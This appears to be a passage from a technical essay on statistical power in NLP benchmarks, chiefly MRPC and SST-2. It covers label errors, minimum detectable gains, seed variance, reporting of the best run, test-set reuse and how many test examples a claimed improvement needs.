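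On 11 of the 500 SST-2 sentences, a majority of the workers disagreed with the label, but they never rejected a label unanimously. Blatantly wrong labels are therefore rare, probably under 0.6% of the test set. If the majority was right on all 11 sentences, the ceiling is about 97.8%, and scores have no room left to rise. If the labels were right, the sample gives no sign of a ceiling below 100%.

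The most direct check of the sentiment labels points to more errors. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four classifiers on each of six datasets and collected the test sentences that all four got wrong. Of these, 452 came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2. Barnes and colleagues removed the sentences with incorrect labels, which left 361, so they judged 91 labels to be wrong, or 4.1% of the treebank's 2,210 test sentences.

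That percentage does not carry over to SST-2. Barnes and colleagues used the original five classes, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and some of the 91 sentences probably had neutral labels, which SST-2 leaves out. They also checked only sentences that every classifier got wrong. This is a good way to find wrong labels, but it misses any that a classifier happened to match. A sentence labelled positive that should have been neutral is a particular problem for SST-2, because neither permitted answer is correct. The boundary of the neutral class is also unclear. In *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) used new labels for the treebank's validation set to argue that its "neutral" class combines absence of sentiment with mixed and uncertain sentiment.

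Work on other datasets shows how a proper audit could be done. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, had five workers examine each one, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of them supported it. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) followed a similar protocol on Amazon reviews and on IMDB, a set of whole film reviews. SST-2 also covers film reviews, but its labels come from readers of isolated sentences, while IMDB's come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so an error rate for one would be a poor guide to the other. Language models may now be able to do the flagging. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared model and crowd ratings on SummEval, a dataset of rated summaries, and found that expert ratings favoured the models where the two differed.

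### Headroom and the smallest detectable gain

Models have few test examples left to gain on MRPC and SST-2. In May 2020, the best model on MRPC got 138 pairs wrong, and a new model needed a net gain of about 28 correct pairs to reach the minimum detectable effect (MDE). The best model on SST-2 got 51 sentences wrong, and a new model needed a net gain of about 19.

Wrong labels use up part of the remaining errors. If a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, the ceiling is $1-w$, and headroom is smaller than the MDE when

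$$(1-w)-\text{best accuracy}<\text{MDE},\quad\text{or}\quad w>1-\text{best accuracy}-\text{MDE}.$$

For MRPC in May 2020, this gives $8.0-1.62$, or about 6.4% of labels. For SST-2, it gives $2.8-1.02$, or about 1.8%. The table repeats the calculation with the January 2022 scores, using the agreement regression and the short formula to update the MDE. All the table's values except the accuracies are calculated, and nobody has measured $w$.

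| Benchmark and date | Best accuracy | Examples still wrong | Net gain needed | Wrong labels that would make headroom equal the MDE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MRPC, May 2020 | 92.0% | 138 | 28 | 6.4% (110) |
| MRPC, January 2022 | 92.6% | 128 | 27 | 5.8% (101) |
| SST-2, May 2020 | 97.2% | 51 | 19 | 1.8% (32) |
| SST-2, January 2022 | 97.9% | 38 | 17 | 1.2% (21) |

As scores rise, the minimum detectable effect (MDE) shrinks more slowly than the number of remaining errors, so it takes fewer bad labels to reduce the number of correctable errors to the MDE. The regression probably overstates how often models this accurate disagree, so the true MDE on SST-2 may be a few sentences below 17.

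Workers unanimously rejected 5% to 7.5% of MRPC labels, a range that includes the 5.8% threshold. Headroom may already be smaller than the MDE, depending on how many of those labels are wrong and how many follow a looser standard. For SST-2, the blatant errors alone are too few to reach the threshold, but the total passes 21 if a quarter of the 91 labels that Barnes and colleagues rejected also count as errors in the two-class version. Headroom smaller than the MDE is therefore plausible but unproven for both benchmarks. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would do much to settle the question and would be the natural start of any repair.

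These thresholds apply to comparisons between separately trained models, which make up most leaderboard entries. If a new model kept all of the old model's correct answers, it would need to correct far fewer errors to show a detectable gain, so less headroom could be enough.

### High scores and simple failures

Models could run out of room to improve on SST-2 without having mastered sentiment. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language models the way engineers test software, with many small cases aimed at one ability at a time. Some cases come from templates with a known answer, such as "I didn't love the food". Others make an edit to an existing sentence that should either leave the answer unchanged, such as swapping one city for another, or move it in a known direction.

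Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST-2, with accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. When a neutral phrase separated the negation from the praise ("I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great"), BERT failed 74.0% of the time and RoBERTa 30.2%. Yet on the 18% of SST-2 validation sentences that contain negation, the same models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate. Many of those sentences presumably contain a "not" that doesn't affect the sentiment. Barnes and colleagues had found something similar in their own data, where the negation was irrelevant to the sentiment in 80% of the negated sentences that classifiers got right and 25% of those they got wrong.

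Ribeiro and colleagues tested two paraphrase models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on Quora questions rather than MRPC. Both were about 91% accurate, but they usually treated pairs like "Is Jordan Perry an advisor?" and "Did Jordan Perry use to be an advisor?" as the same question. BERT failed 61.8% of such pairs and RoBERTa 96.8%. Swapping the order of the two questions sometimes changed the answer.

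These failure rates don't measure how often the models make mistakes on ordinary text. Cases from one template are nearly identical, so a rate close to 100% may reflect one mistake counted hundreds of times. The SST-2 models also did badly on neutral sentences (BERT failed 94.6% of one set), as expected, since their training data had only positive and negative labels. The negation results are a fairer test because SST-2 is supposed to cover negation.

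Later tests have found fewer failures in larger models, but still some. *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), which uses a language model to generate test cases, reports that smaller models, including a compact version of BERT trained on SST-2, still made errors on negation. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 rules for how edits to the input should affect a model's answers, across four tasks including sentiment analysis. Models broke the rules 18% of the time on average, and GPT-4 did best at 14%. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) also found errors in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though their sentiment test started from only 50 chat messages.

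Some of the newer test cases are doubtful. One example from Racharak and colleagues changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried" and expects the same sentiment, although the typo produces a different English word. Behavioural tests therefore need a label audit too. None of these larger models is current, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

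## How large claimed improvements are and how much scores vary between training runs

MRPC and SST-2 would still be large enough for comparing models if each new model beat the last by two or three points. To see how large gains usually are, Card and colleagues surveyed 14 papers whose models scored at least as high as BERT on the GLUE leaderboard. They recorded 119 accuracy comparisons, and the papers claimed to improve on the state of the art in 57 of them.

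### Claimed and forecast gains

Eight papers claimed improvements on MRPC, averaging 0.63 points, or about 11 sentence pairs. Seven claimed improvements on SST-2, averaging 0.57 points, or about 10 sentences. These averages are rough because they come from so few papers, but the top of the 95% confidence interval for MRPC is 1.18 points, still well below the minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 1.62. For SST-2, the top of the interval is 1.05 points, about the same as the MDE of 1.02.

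The true gains were probably smaller than these averages, which include only comparisons that the new model won. A slightly better model that was unlucky on the test set would not have led to a claim. Many of the papers also started from lower scores than the leaders had reached by May 2020, and gains tend to shrink as scores rise.

Card and colleagues fitted a regression that uses the task and the previous best accuracy to predict the gain the next record will bring. Each additional point of previous best accuracy lowers the predicted gain by 0.26 points. Their figures imply that the surveyed papers started from an average of about 89.7% on MRPC and 95.7% on SST-2. By May 2020 the best accuracies were 92.0% and 97.2%, so the predicted gains fall to 0.03 and 0.18 points. The table gives the power to detect each gain, calculated with the agreement regression and the short formula for the standard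 error.

| | MRPC | SST-2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average claimed gain (points) | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Power to detect it | 20% | 36% |
| Forecast gain (points) | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Power to detect it | 3% | 8% |

The forecasts are much weaker evidence than the average claimed gains for the view that typical gains are too small to detect. The regression accounts for 69% of the variation in gains ($R^2=0.69$), but its typical error is 1.31 points, about twice the average claimed gain on either dataset, so it cannot distinguish a future gain of 0.03 points from one of 0.6. For WNLI it predicts that the next record will be 1.17 points lower than the old one, which is impossible because a new record must be higher. On MRPC the predicted gain turns negative once the best accuracy passes about 92.1%, and the record has since reached 92.6%.

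### The power of past claims

Card and colleagues also estimated how many of these 57 past claims came from adequately powered comparisons and how many would have been statistically significant. To calculate the power for each claim, they predicted its gain and agreement rate from all the other comparisons. They estimated that 26 claims (46%) had adequate power. Using the gain each paper reported and the predicted agreement rate, they estimated that 29 (51%) would have been significant. Only 21 (37%) met both conditions.

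These figures pool all the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy, so the shares for MRPC and SST-2 alone are probably lower. The power estimates also look somewhat too high. Their 70% average would make about 40 of the 57 claims significant, 11 more than the estimate from the reported gains.

Statisticians disagree about whether to calculate the power of a finished experiment. The most influential objection, from John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey in 2001, is that post-hoc power only restates the p-value. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations*, an essay on a blog about research methods in psychology, accepts this but argues that the objection applies less widely than many researchers think. An experiment's true power does not depend on when someone calculates it, and researchers routinely plan new experiments around effects measured in earlier ones.

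According to the essay, the real difficulty is that a single power estimate is uncertain. In one example, a study has an estimated power of 65%, but the plausible range is 6% to 99%. A set of studies is more informative because readers can compare the number of significant results with the number expected from the power estimates.

The estimate of 46% avoids the circularity that Hoenig and Heisey described, because a claim's own gain isn't used to calculate its power. However, the estimate relies on the gains from other claims, which are also a selected sample because papers claim only improvements. When Card and colleagues instead treated each reported gain as the true one, 37% of claims reached the MDE. Under other assumptions about how often models agree, the share ranged from 27% to 78%. The survey is therefore good evidence that many claims were underpowered, but it does not provide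 a reliable count.

Researchers can make a cleaner check with validation data, because they can estimate power before they see any test result. In the SQuAD 2.0 check described earlier, 14 of the 19 submissions with enough power on validation data were significantly better on the test set. Only three of the other 124 were, and newer submissions overtook each of those within five days. However, improvements are easier to detect on SQuAD 2.0 than on MRPC or SST-2, because it has 8,862 test questions and its significant records averaged gains of 2.23 points.

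### Trained models and training methods

All of these calculations compare trained models, each with one fixed set of weights. McNemar's test can show that one such model is more accurate than another over the population of examples. Researchers often want to make the broader claim that a new training method produces better models. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, produces a different model and usually a different score. Card and colleagues left claims about methods aside because too few papers reported how much their scores varied between runs.

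Most models in the survey were fine-tuned, meaning that researchers took a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on the benchmark's examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, the bigger of the two standard BERT models, 625 times on MRPC and 225 times on SST-2. Between runs, they changed only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which contains 0.0006% of the model's weights. Some MRPC runs failed, doing little better than a program that always answers "equivalent".

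Failed runs come largely from the training recipe. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) traced them to vanishing gradients, where the model's lower layers receive almost no signal about how to change. Their remedy was to take smaller steps early in training and go through the data 20 times instead of three. Many researchers had blamed MRPC's small training set, but when Mosbach and colleagues cut it to 1,000 examples and kept the number of training steps the same, no runs failed. Researchers can therefore remove most of this variation without replacing the dataset.

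Two later studies used other models. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large five times on each of several tasks. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, in points.

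| Study | Model | Score | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large | MRPC validation, accuracy and F1 averaged | 625 | 6.1 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, usual recipe | BERT-large | MRPC validation, F1 | 25 | 3.9 |
| Mosbach and colleagues, stabler recipe | BERT-large | MRPC validation, F1 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Jordan | BERT-large | MRPC test, accuracy | 1,000 | 2.24 |
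| Jordan | BERT-base | MRPC test, accuracy | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | MRPC validation, accuracy | 5 | 0.93 |
| Dodge and colleagues | BERT-large | SST-2 validation, accuracy | 225 | 0.28 |

Even without failed runs, MRPC scores vary by 0.8 or 0.9 points, which is more than the average claimed gain. SST-2 scores vary much less, perhaps partly because SST-2 has about 18 times as many training examples.

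Some of this variation reflects the small test set and not the quality of the models. Two runs can be equally accurate over the population and still miss different sentences, so that one happens to do better on a given test set. If the errors on different examples are independent, the standard deviation from this source alone is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}},$$

where $d$ is the disagreement rate between two runs and $n$ is the number of examples. The runs by Zhou and colleagues disagreed on 1.9% of SST-2's 872 validation sentences, which gives 0.33 points, close to the 0.28 that Dodge and colleagues measured with a different model. (For MRPC, Zhou and colleagues report that pairs of runs were both right on only 52% of examples. Runs that average 90% accuracy must both be right on at least 80%, so that figure cannot be correct.)

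Jordan separated the variation between runs on MRPC into differences in true accuracy and noise from the limited test set. For BERT-base, the observed standard deviation was 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21, so most of the variation came from the limited test set. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some runs did produce much better models than others.

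McNemar's test accounts for chance in which examples are in the test set, but not for differences in true accuracy between training runs of the same method. With one run per method, the smallest detectable gain on MRPC rises from 1.62 points to about 1.8 if runs vary as much as BERT-base's, and to about 8.4 if they vary as much as BERT-large's. A claim about a stable training method is therefore only slightly harder to support than a claim about a trained model, but a claim about an unstable method has almost no chance of being supported without repeated runs.

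Few researchers have followed this advice. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 85 NLP papers, 24 of which used a single fixed seed. Changing the fine-tuning seed leaves out other sources of variation. For SST-2, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) varied the sample of training sentences as well as the starting weights, and notes that BERT's pretraining is also subject to chance.

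Repeated runs on one test set cannot replace a larger test set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that each give the same answers every time and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Every repetition gives the same two-question lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Current language models often give different answers to the same question without retraining, and Wang found that this usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging over many answers can greatly reduce this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between two and four.

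### Reporting the best run

Suppose two teams use the same training method. One team trains a single model and reports its score, while the other trains ten and reports the highest. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. Given how much BERT-base's scores vary on MRPC, the second team will appear to lead by 1.2 points. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of runs.

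| Runs by the second team | Apparent gain on MRPC (standard deviation 0.80) | Apparent gain on SST-2 (standard deviation 0.28) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 1.57 | 0.55 |

Five runs are enough to create a larger gain on MRPC than the average claim in the survey. On SST-2 it takes about 25.

Dodge and colleagues showed how much variation between training runs can change a ranking. Their best BERT run scored 91.4 on MRPC's validation set, compared with 88.0 and 90.7 in earlier papers that used the same model. It also beat the published scores of three newer models, XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). On SST-2 the best run reached 95.1%, up from 92.5% and 93.2%, but the newer models still scored higher.

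A run with a high validation score does not always do better on new examples. When Jordan picked the top 15% of BERT-base runs by validation score, those runs scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For BERT-large, validation and test scores were more strongly related, so choosing the run with the best validation score tends to find a better model. A team that chooses a run this way and then uses the test set once can fairly claim to have a better trained model, but it needs other evidence that its method is better.

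Comparing only the best runs can also hide a real improvement in the method. The training recipe of Mosbach and colleagues raised the average F1 on MRPC from 84.0 to 90.3, but the best of 25 runs rose only from 91.2 to 91.7, because the old recipe also scored well in the runs that did not fail.

The same selection effect weakens another finding by Dodge and colleagues, that some seeds are better than others. They tested whether the best seed differed from the worst, out of 25 on MRPC and 15 on SST-2. Picking the extremes first makes a low p-value likely even if all seeds are equally good. After a correction for the number of possible pairs, the evidence still supports the finding for starting weights on MRPC and for the order of training examples on SST-2, but not for order on MRPC or starting weights on SST-2.

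### Repeated use of one test set

A whole field can select for lucky results in the same way. Researchers repeatedly adopt whatever scored well on a leaderboard, and some of those choices will suit the particular test examples without improving accuracy in general.

In theory, choosing models based on earlier test scores could quickly make a test set unreliable. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that if researchers choose $k$ models without using the $n$ test examples, the largest gap between a test score and the true accuracy is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they choose each model based on earlier test scores, the gap can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 100 models, the second expression is nearly five times the first.

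Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models can be scored accurately on a set of 50,000 images from ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. If researchers choose the models in advance, standard theory guarantees with 95% probability that the scores of 257,397 models will all be within one point of their true accuracy. The same kind of calculation for SST-2, with models at 97.2% accuracy, gives only about five models. On MRPC, the guarantee doesn't hold for even one model, because a single score has a standard error of 0.65 points.

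These are worst-case guarantees, and actual overfitting has been much milder. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones, so years of reuse had done little or no damage to the rankings. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou found no overfitting on MNIST, the handwritten-digit benchmark.

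Mania and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found an average agreement rate of 85%, compared with the 62% expected if errors were independent. Similar models tend to get the same examples right or wrong, so trying many of them produces fewer extreme scores than trying many unrelated models would. Strong models on MRPC and SST-2 are also similar. Card and colleagues' regression predicts agreement of about 94% on MRPC and 97.5% on SST-2, compared with 85% and 95% for independent errors.

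Similarity between models probably protects less against overfitting on such small test sets. For CIFAR-10 models with about 97% accuracy and 97.5% agreement, Mania and colleagues calculated that this similarity raised the number of models researchers could safely test about tenfold. A tenfold increase on SST-2 would still allow only about 50 models, far fewer than researchers have tried. Other work they cite suggests that having many classes makes a test set harder to overfit, but MRPC and SST-2 have only two each.

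The image replications are also more reassuring about large gains than about the half-point gains typical of MRPC and SST-2. To measure overfitting on these two datasets directly, researchers would have to collect and label new examples by the original methods and rescore the old models on them.

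## How many test examples a claim of improvement needs

Anyone who designs or extends a benchmark has to choose a gain worth detecting and work out how many test examples that takes. To detect gains as large as the surveyed papers claimed, MRPC needs about six times as many test examples as it has and SST-2 about three times as many, and detecting smaller gains takes far more.

### The paired sample-size formula

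Let $\Delta$ be the new model's true gain in accuracy and $d$, as before, the disagreement rate. The earlier formula for the smallest detectable gain used one standard error throughout. A more exact version uses $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the significance threshold, because the test assumes equally accurate models, and $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$ for the spread of measured differences around $\Delta$. For 80% power, the point 0.84 standard errors below $\Delta$ has to coincide with the threshold:

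$$\Delta-0.84\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Since $\Delta^2$ is usually much smaller than $d$, $n\approx 7.85\,d/\Delta^2$ is a good approximation. Halving the gain therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, and halving the disagreement rate halves it. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 and requires about a third more examples.

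In the running example of a two-point gain with 10% disagreement, the formula gives 1,960 examples. This agrees with the simulation by Card and colleagues, in which 2,000 examples gave nearly 80% power.

### Sizes for MRPC and SST-2

The table applies the formula to the best accuracies of May 2020, 92.0% on MRPC and 97.2% on SST-2, using disagreement rates from the agreement regression. All the sizes are calculated and rounded.

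| True gain | MRPC pairs needed | SST-2 sentences needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 4,300 | 1,950 |
| 0.5 points | 16,600 | 7,100 |
| 0.1 points | 400,000 | 162,000 |
| Average claimed gain (0.63 and 0.57 points) | 10,600 | 5,500 |
| Forecast gain (0.03 and 0.18 points) | 4.4 million | 51,000 |
| *Current test set* | *1,725* | *1,821* |

Moving examples from the training data to the test set would not be enough for MRPC, because the whole corpus has 5,801 pairs, about half of what the average claimed gain requires. SST-2 has 9,613 whole sentences labeled positive or negative, more than the 5,500 needed, but most of them are now training data.

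The forecast row deserves much less trust than the one above it because the forecasts are so imprecise. With rounding alone, a forecast of "0.03 points" could mean anything from 0.025 to 0.035, so the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from 3.2 million to 6.4 million. The row still shows how quickly the requirement grows as gains approach zero. If the true gain on MRPC were half the average claimed gain, a test would need about 41,000 pairs.

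The required sizes also depend on how much the two models' errors overlap. If the new model gets right everything the old one did and some more, $d$ equals $\Delta$. Detecting the average claimed gain then takes about 1,240 pairs on MRPC and 1,370 sentences on SST-2, fewer than the test sets have. If the two models' errors were independent, it would take about 28,000 pairs and 11,900 sentences.

More accurate models agree on more examples, so a claim of a given gain needs slightly fewer test examples. At the January 2022 accuracies of 92.6% on MRPC and 97.9% on SST-2, the average claimed gains would need about 9,900 sentence pairs on MRPC and 4,500 sentences on SST-2. This helps little in practice, because gains of that size also become rarer as accuracy rises.

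These figures apply to comparisons between two trained models. For comparisons between training methods, a larger test set eventually stops helping, because true accuracy also varies between runs. Even if that variation is as small as BERT-base's, the smallest detectable gain on MRPC with one run per method is about 0.8 points, however many sentence pairs the test set has. Detecting a gain of 0.63 points would take repeated runs as well as more pairs.

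### Validation sets

Researchers make many of their choices on the validation sets, which are smaller still. Solving the formula for $\Delta$ instead of $n$ gives the minimum detectable effect (MDE). The MDE is 4.2 points for two models with about 88% accuracy on MRPC's 408 validation pairs, and 1.9 points for two models with about 95% accuracy on SST-2's 872 validation sentences. In both cases, the better model must get about 17 more examples right than the other.

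A team that uses these sets to choose between two learning rates or two versions of a model will therefore usually be comparing scores whose difference it cannot distinguish from chance. This does little harm if the team only wants a reasonable setting, since picking the higher score is still better than picking at random. It becomes a problem when a paper presents a one-point difference on the validation set as evidence that some component of the model helps.

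### How the requirement changes with accuracy

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that benchmarks must become much harder, much larger or both. They compare a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%, each of which removes 5% of the remaining errors. They write that a few thousand examples would be enough for the first, while the second "requires two orders of magnitude more evaluation data".

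The hundredfold figure follows from the formula if the disagreement rate stays the same, because the gain is ten times smaller and $n$ is inversely proportional to its square. But the disagreement rate has to fall unless it was already very low. Two models with accuracies of 98% and 98.1% make errors on 2.0% and 1.9% of examples, so they can disagree on at most 3.9%, whereas the agreement regression predicts that models at 80% and 81% disagree on about 12.5%.

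With the regression's disagreement rates, the first comparison needs about 9,800 examples and the second about 126,000, or 13 times as many. Both figures are extrapolations. Card and colleagues warned that the regression's data lean towards high accuracies, and the regression overstates disagreement when accuracy is near 100%. But other assumptions give similar ratios, about 12 if the errors are independent and ten if disagreement falls in proportion to the error rate.

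Bowman and Dahl's practical conclusion still holds after the correction. A test set of 126,000 examples is 69 times the size of SST-2's. If each new model removes the same share of the remaining errors, and disagreement shrinks along with those errors, the test set has to double every time the error rate halves. The only way to avoid this is to use harder examples, which keep the error rate up.

### Models that give different answers each time

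A fine-tuned classifier gives the same label to a sentence every time, but a language model that samples its answers may not. Miller gives a more general formula that covers both:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a significance level of 5% and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. A model's expected score on a question is its average score over endless repetitions, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a single answer's score around its expected score for models A and B, averaged over questions, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers that researchers collect from each model per question. For two classifiers that always give the same answer to a question, $\sigma_A^2$ and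 $\sigma_B^2$ are zero and $\omega^2$ is $d-\Delta^2$, so the formula gives almost the same result as the one above.

In a worked example, Miller assumes that the expected scores of both models are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the answers add no noise of their own. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. These assumptions give $\omega^2=\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{1}{12}-\tfrac{2}{24}=\tfrac{1}{12}$, but Miller mistakenly uses $\tfrac{1}{9}$, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. With $\tfrac{1}{12}$, the answer is 727. The recommendation is still reasonable for a three-point difference, but 1,000 questions are not enough in general. At the disagreement rates expected on MRPC, 1,000 pairs could detect only gains of about 2.2 points or more.

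If each model instead samples one right-or-wrong answer per question, and the expected scores have the same spread as before, detecting a three-point difference takes about 3,600 questions rather than 727. Sampling ten answers per question lowers that to about 1,000. Further answers help less and less because they don't reduce the variance between questions.

MRPC and SST-2 allow a solution that takes less compute, because their answers are single labels. Researchers can use the probability that a language model assigns to "positive" as the score, which removes the sampling noise. Miller recommends this for any test where the model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

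Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On a true-or-false test, if a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly at normal temperature, it will always get that question right at temperature zero. If it has a 40% chance, it will always get the question wrong. The answers to each question no longer vary, but the model's expected scores differ more from question to question. In Miller's example, the variance between questions triples. Wang observed a similar effect on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At a temperature of 0.8, noise from the sampled answers was larger, and at 0.2, noise from the choice of questions was larger, but the total hardly changed.

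Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For most pairs, the variance of the paired difference on a single question was close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the models' accuracy. This is half the variance for two independent models. Wang's explanation is that both models have about the same chance $u$ of answering a given question correctly, and that $u$ is close to 0 or 1 for most questions. If $u$ follows the U-shaped distribution Beta$(p,1-p)$, the variance of the difference, $2u(1-u)$, averages exactly $p(1-p)$.

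This gives a rule of thumb that needs no data on agreement:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

For the average claimed gains, Wang's rule gives about 14,600 pairs on MRPC and 6,600 sentences on SST-2, compared with 10,600 and 5,500 from the regression. The rough match is reassuring because the two estimates rest on different models and benchmarks. Fine-tuned classifiers probably disagree with each other somewhat less than Wang's rule predicts because their answers contain no sampling noise.

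Averaging can reduce noise as much as adding many test questions would. In one example, Wang used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not statistically significant. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors. Reaching 3.5 without averaging would have taken about four times as many tasks.

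An averaged score supports a narrower claim, however. Wang describes two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions. On each question, the first model is right 60% of the time and the second 61%. Enough repeated runs will show that the second is better. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%. Researchers who report averages should make clear that they are comparing typical answers, not the best that each model can do.

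### Related examples

All the formulas so far assume that examples are unrelated. Ten questions about one passage tell researchers less than ten questions about ten passages, because a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of examples from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of examples that share a source. The number of examples needed grows by this factor. If $\rho$ is 0, relatedness costs nothing. If it is 1, every source counts as one example.

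Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without allowing for questions that share a source. On RACE-H, a reading-comprehension test, the correct standard error was 1.1 times the naive one. It was 1.9 times the naive one on MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 3.05 times on DROP, with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Since the number of examples needed grows with the square of the standard error, DROP's questions measure a model's accuracy about as precisely as 1,030 unrelated ones.

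Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well the design effect predicts the actual spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated by changing the names and numbers in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates. With $\rho$ at about 0.74, the design effect for the second set is 7.7, so it gives about as much information as 13 unrelated problems. The measured gap was larger than this predicts, because drawing 100 templates used up much of a limited pool and made those scores steadier. Adding more problems from the same templates would barely help. Qiu calculates that going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

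Qiu found that tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a typical $\rho$ of 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects were worth only about 26 tasks drawn at random, because each project contributed so many. Qiu also showed that researchers can plan for this loss by estimating it from the published results of three earlier systems. The estimates for a typical new system had a median error of 1%, although individual estimates were off by as much as 13%.

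SST-2 has a mild form of the problem, since some of its sentences come from the same review excerpt. Even if a model got either all or none of the sentences from each excerpt right, the design effect would be only about 1.2, and the true value is probably close to 1. Some of MRPC's pairs may also come from reports of the same event. Anyone adding test examples to either dataset should look for new reviews or events rather than take more sentences from the old ones.

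The design effects measured by Miller and Qiu apply to a single model's score. In a paired comparison, much of the effect cancels, leaving only the part that arises when one model tends to beat the other on whole passages at a time. Miller's formula accounts for that part by applying the correction to the differences between the models' scores.

### Many comparisons at once

False positives accumulate over many comparisons, and a leaderboard with only nine models already implies 36 pairwise ones.

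The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The table shows how many examples are then needed to detect the average claimed gain. The last row uses an example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), in which a developer tries eight models with five prompts each and compares every pair of the 40 combinations.

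| Comparisons | Level for each | MRPC pairs needed | SST-2 sentences needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10,600 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 17,900 | 9,400 |
| 36 | 0.0014 | 21,900 | 11,500 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25,100 | 13,100 |
| 780 | 0.00006 | 31,500 | 16,500 |

The number of test examples needed grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from one comparison to 780 only triples it, while halving the gain quadruples it. The table slightly overstates the number needed, because better corrections exist. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, which gives the same protection with more power. When comparisons overlap heavily, as they do when all the models answer the same questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the correlation, provided there are at least 30 examples.

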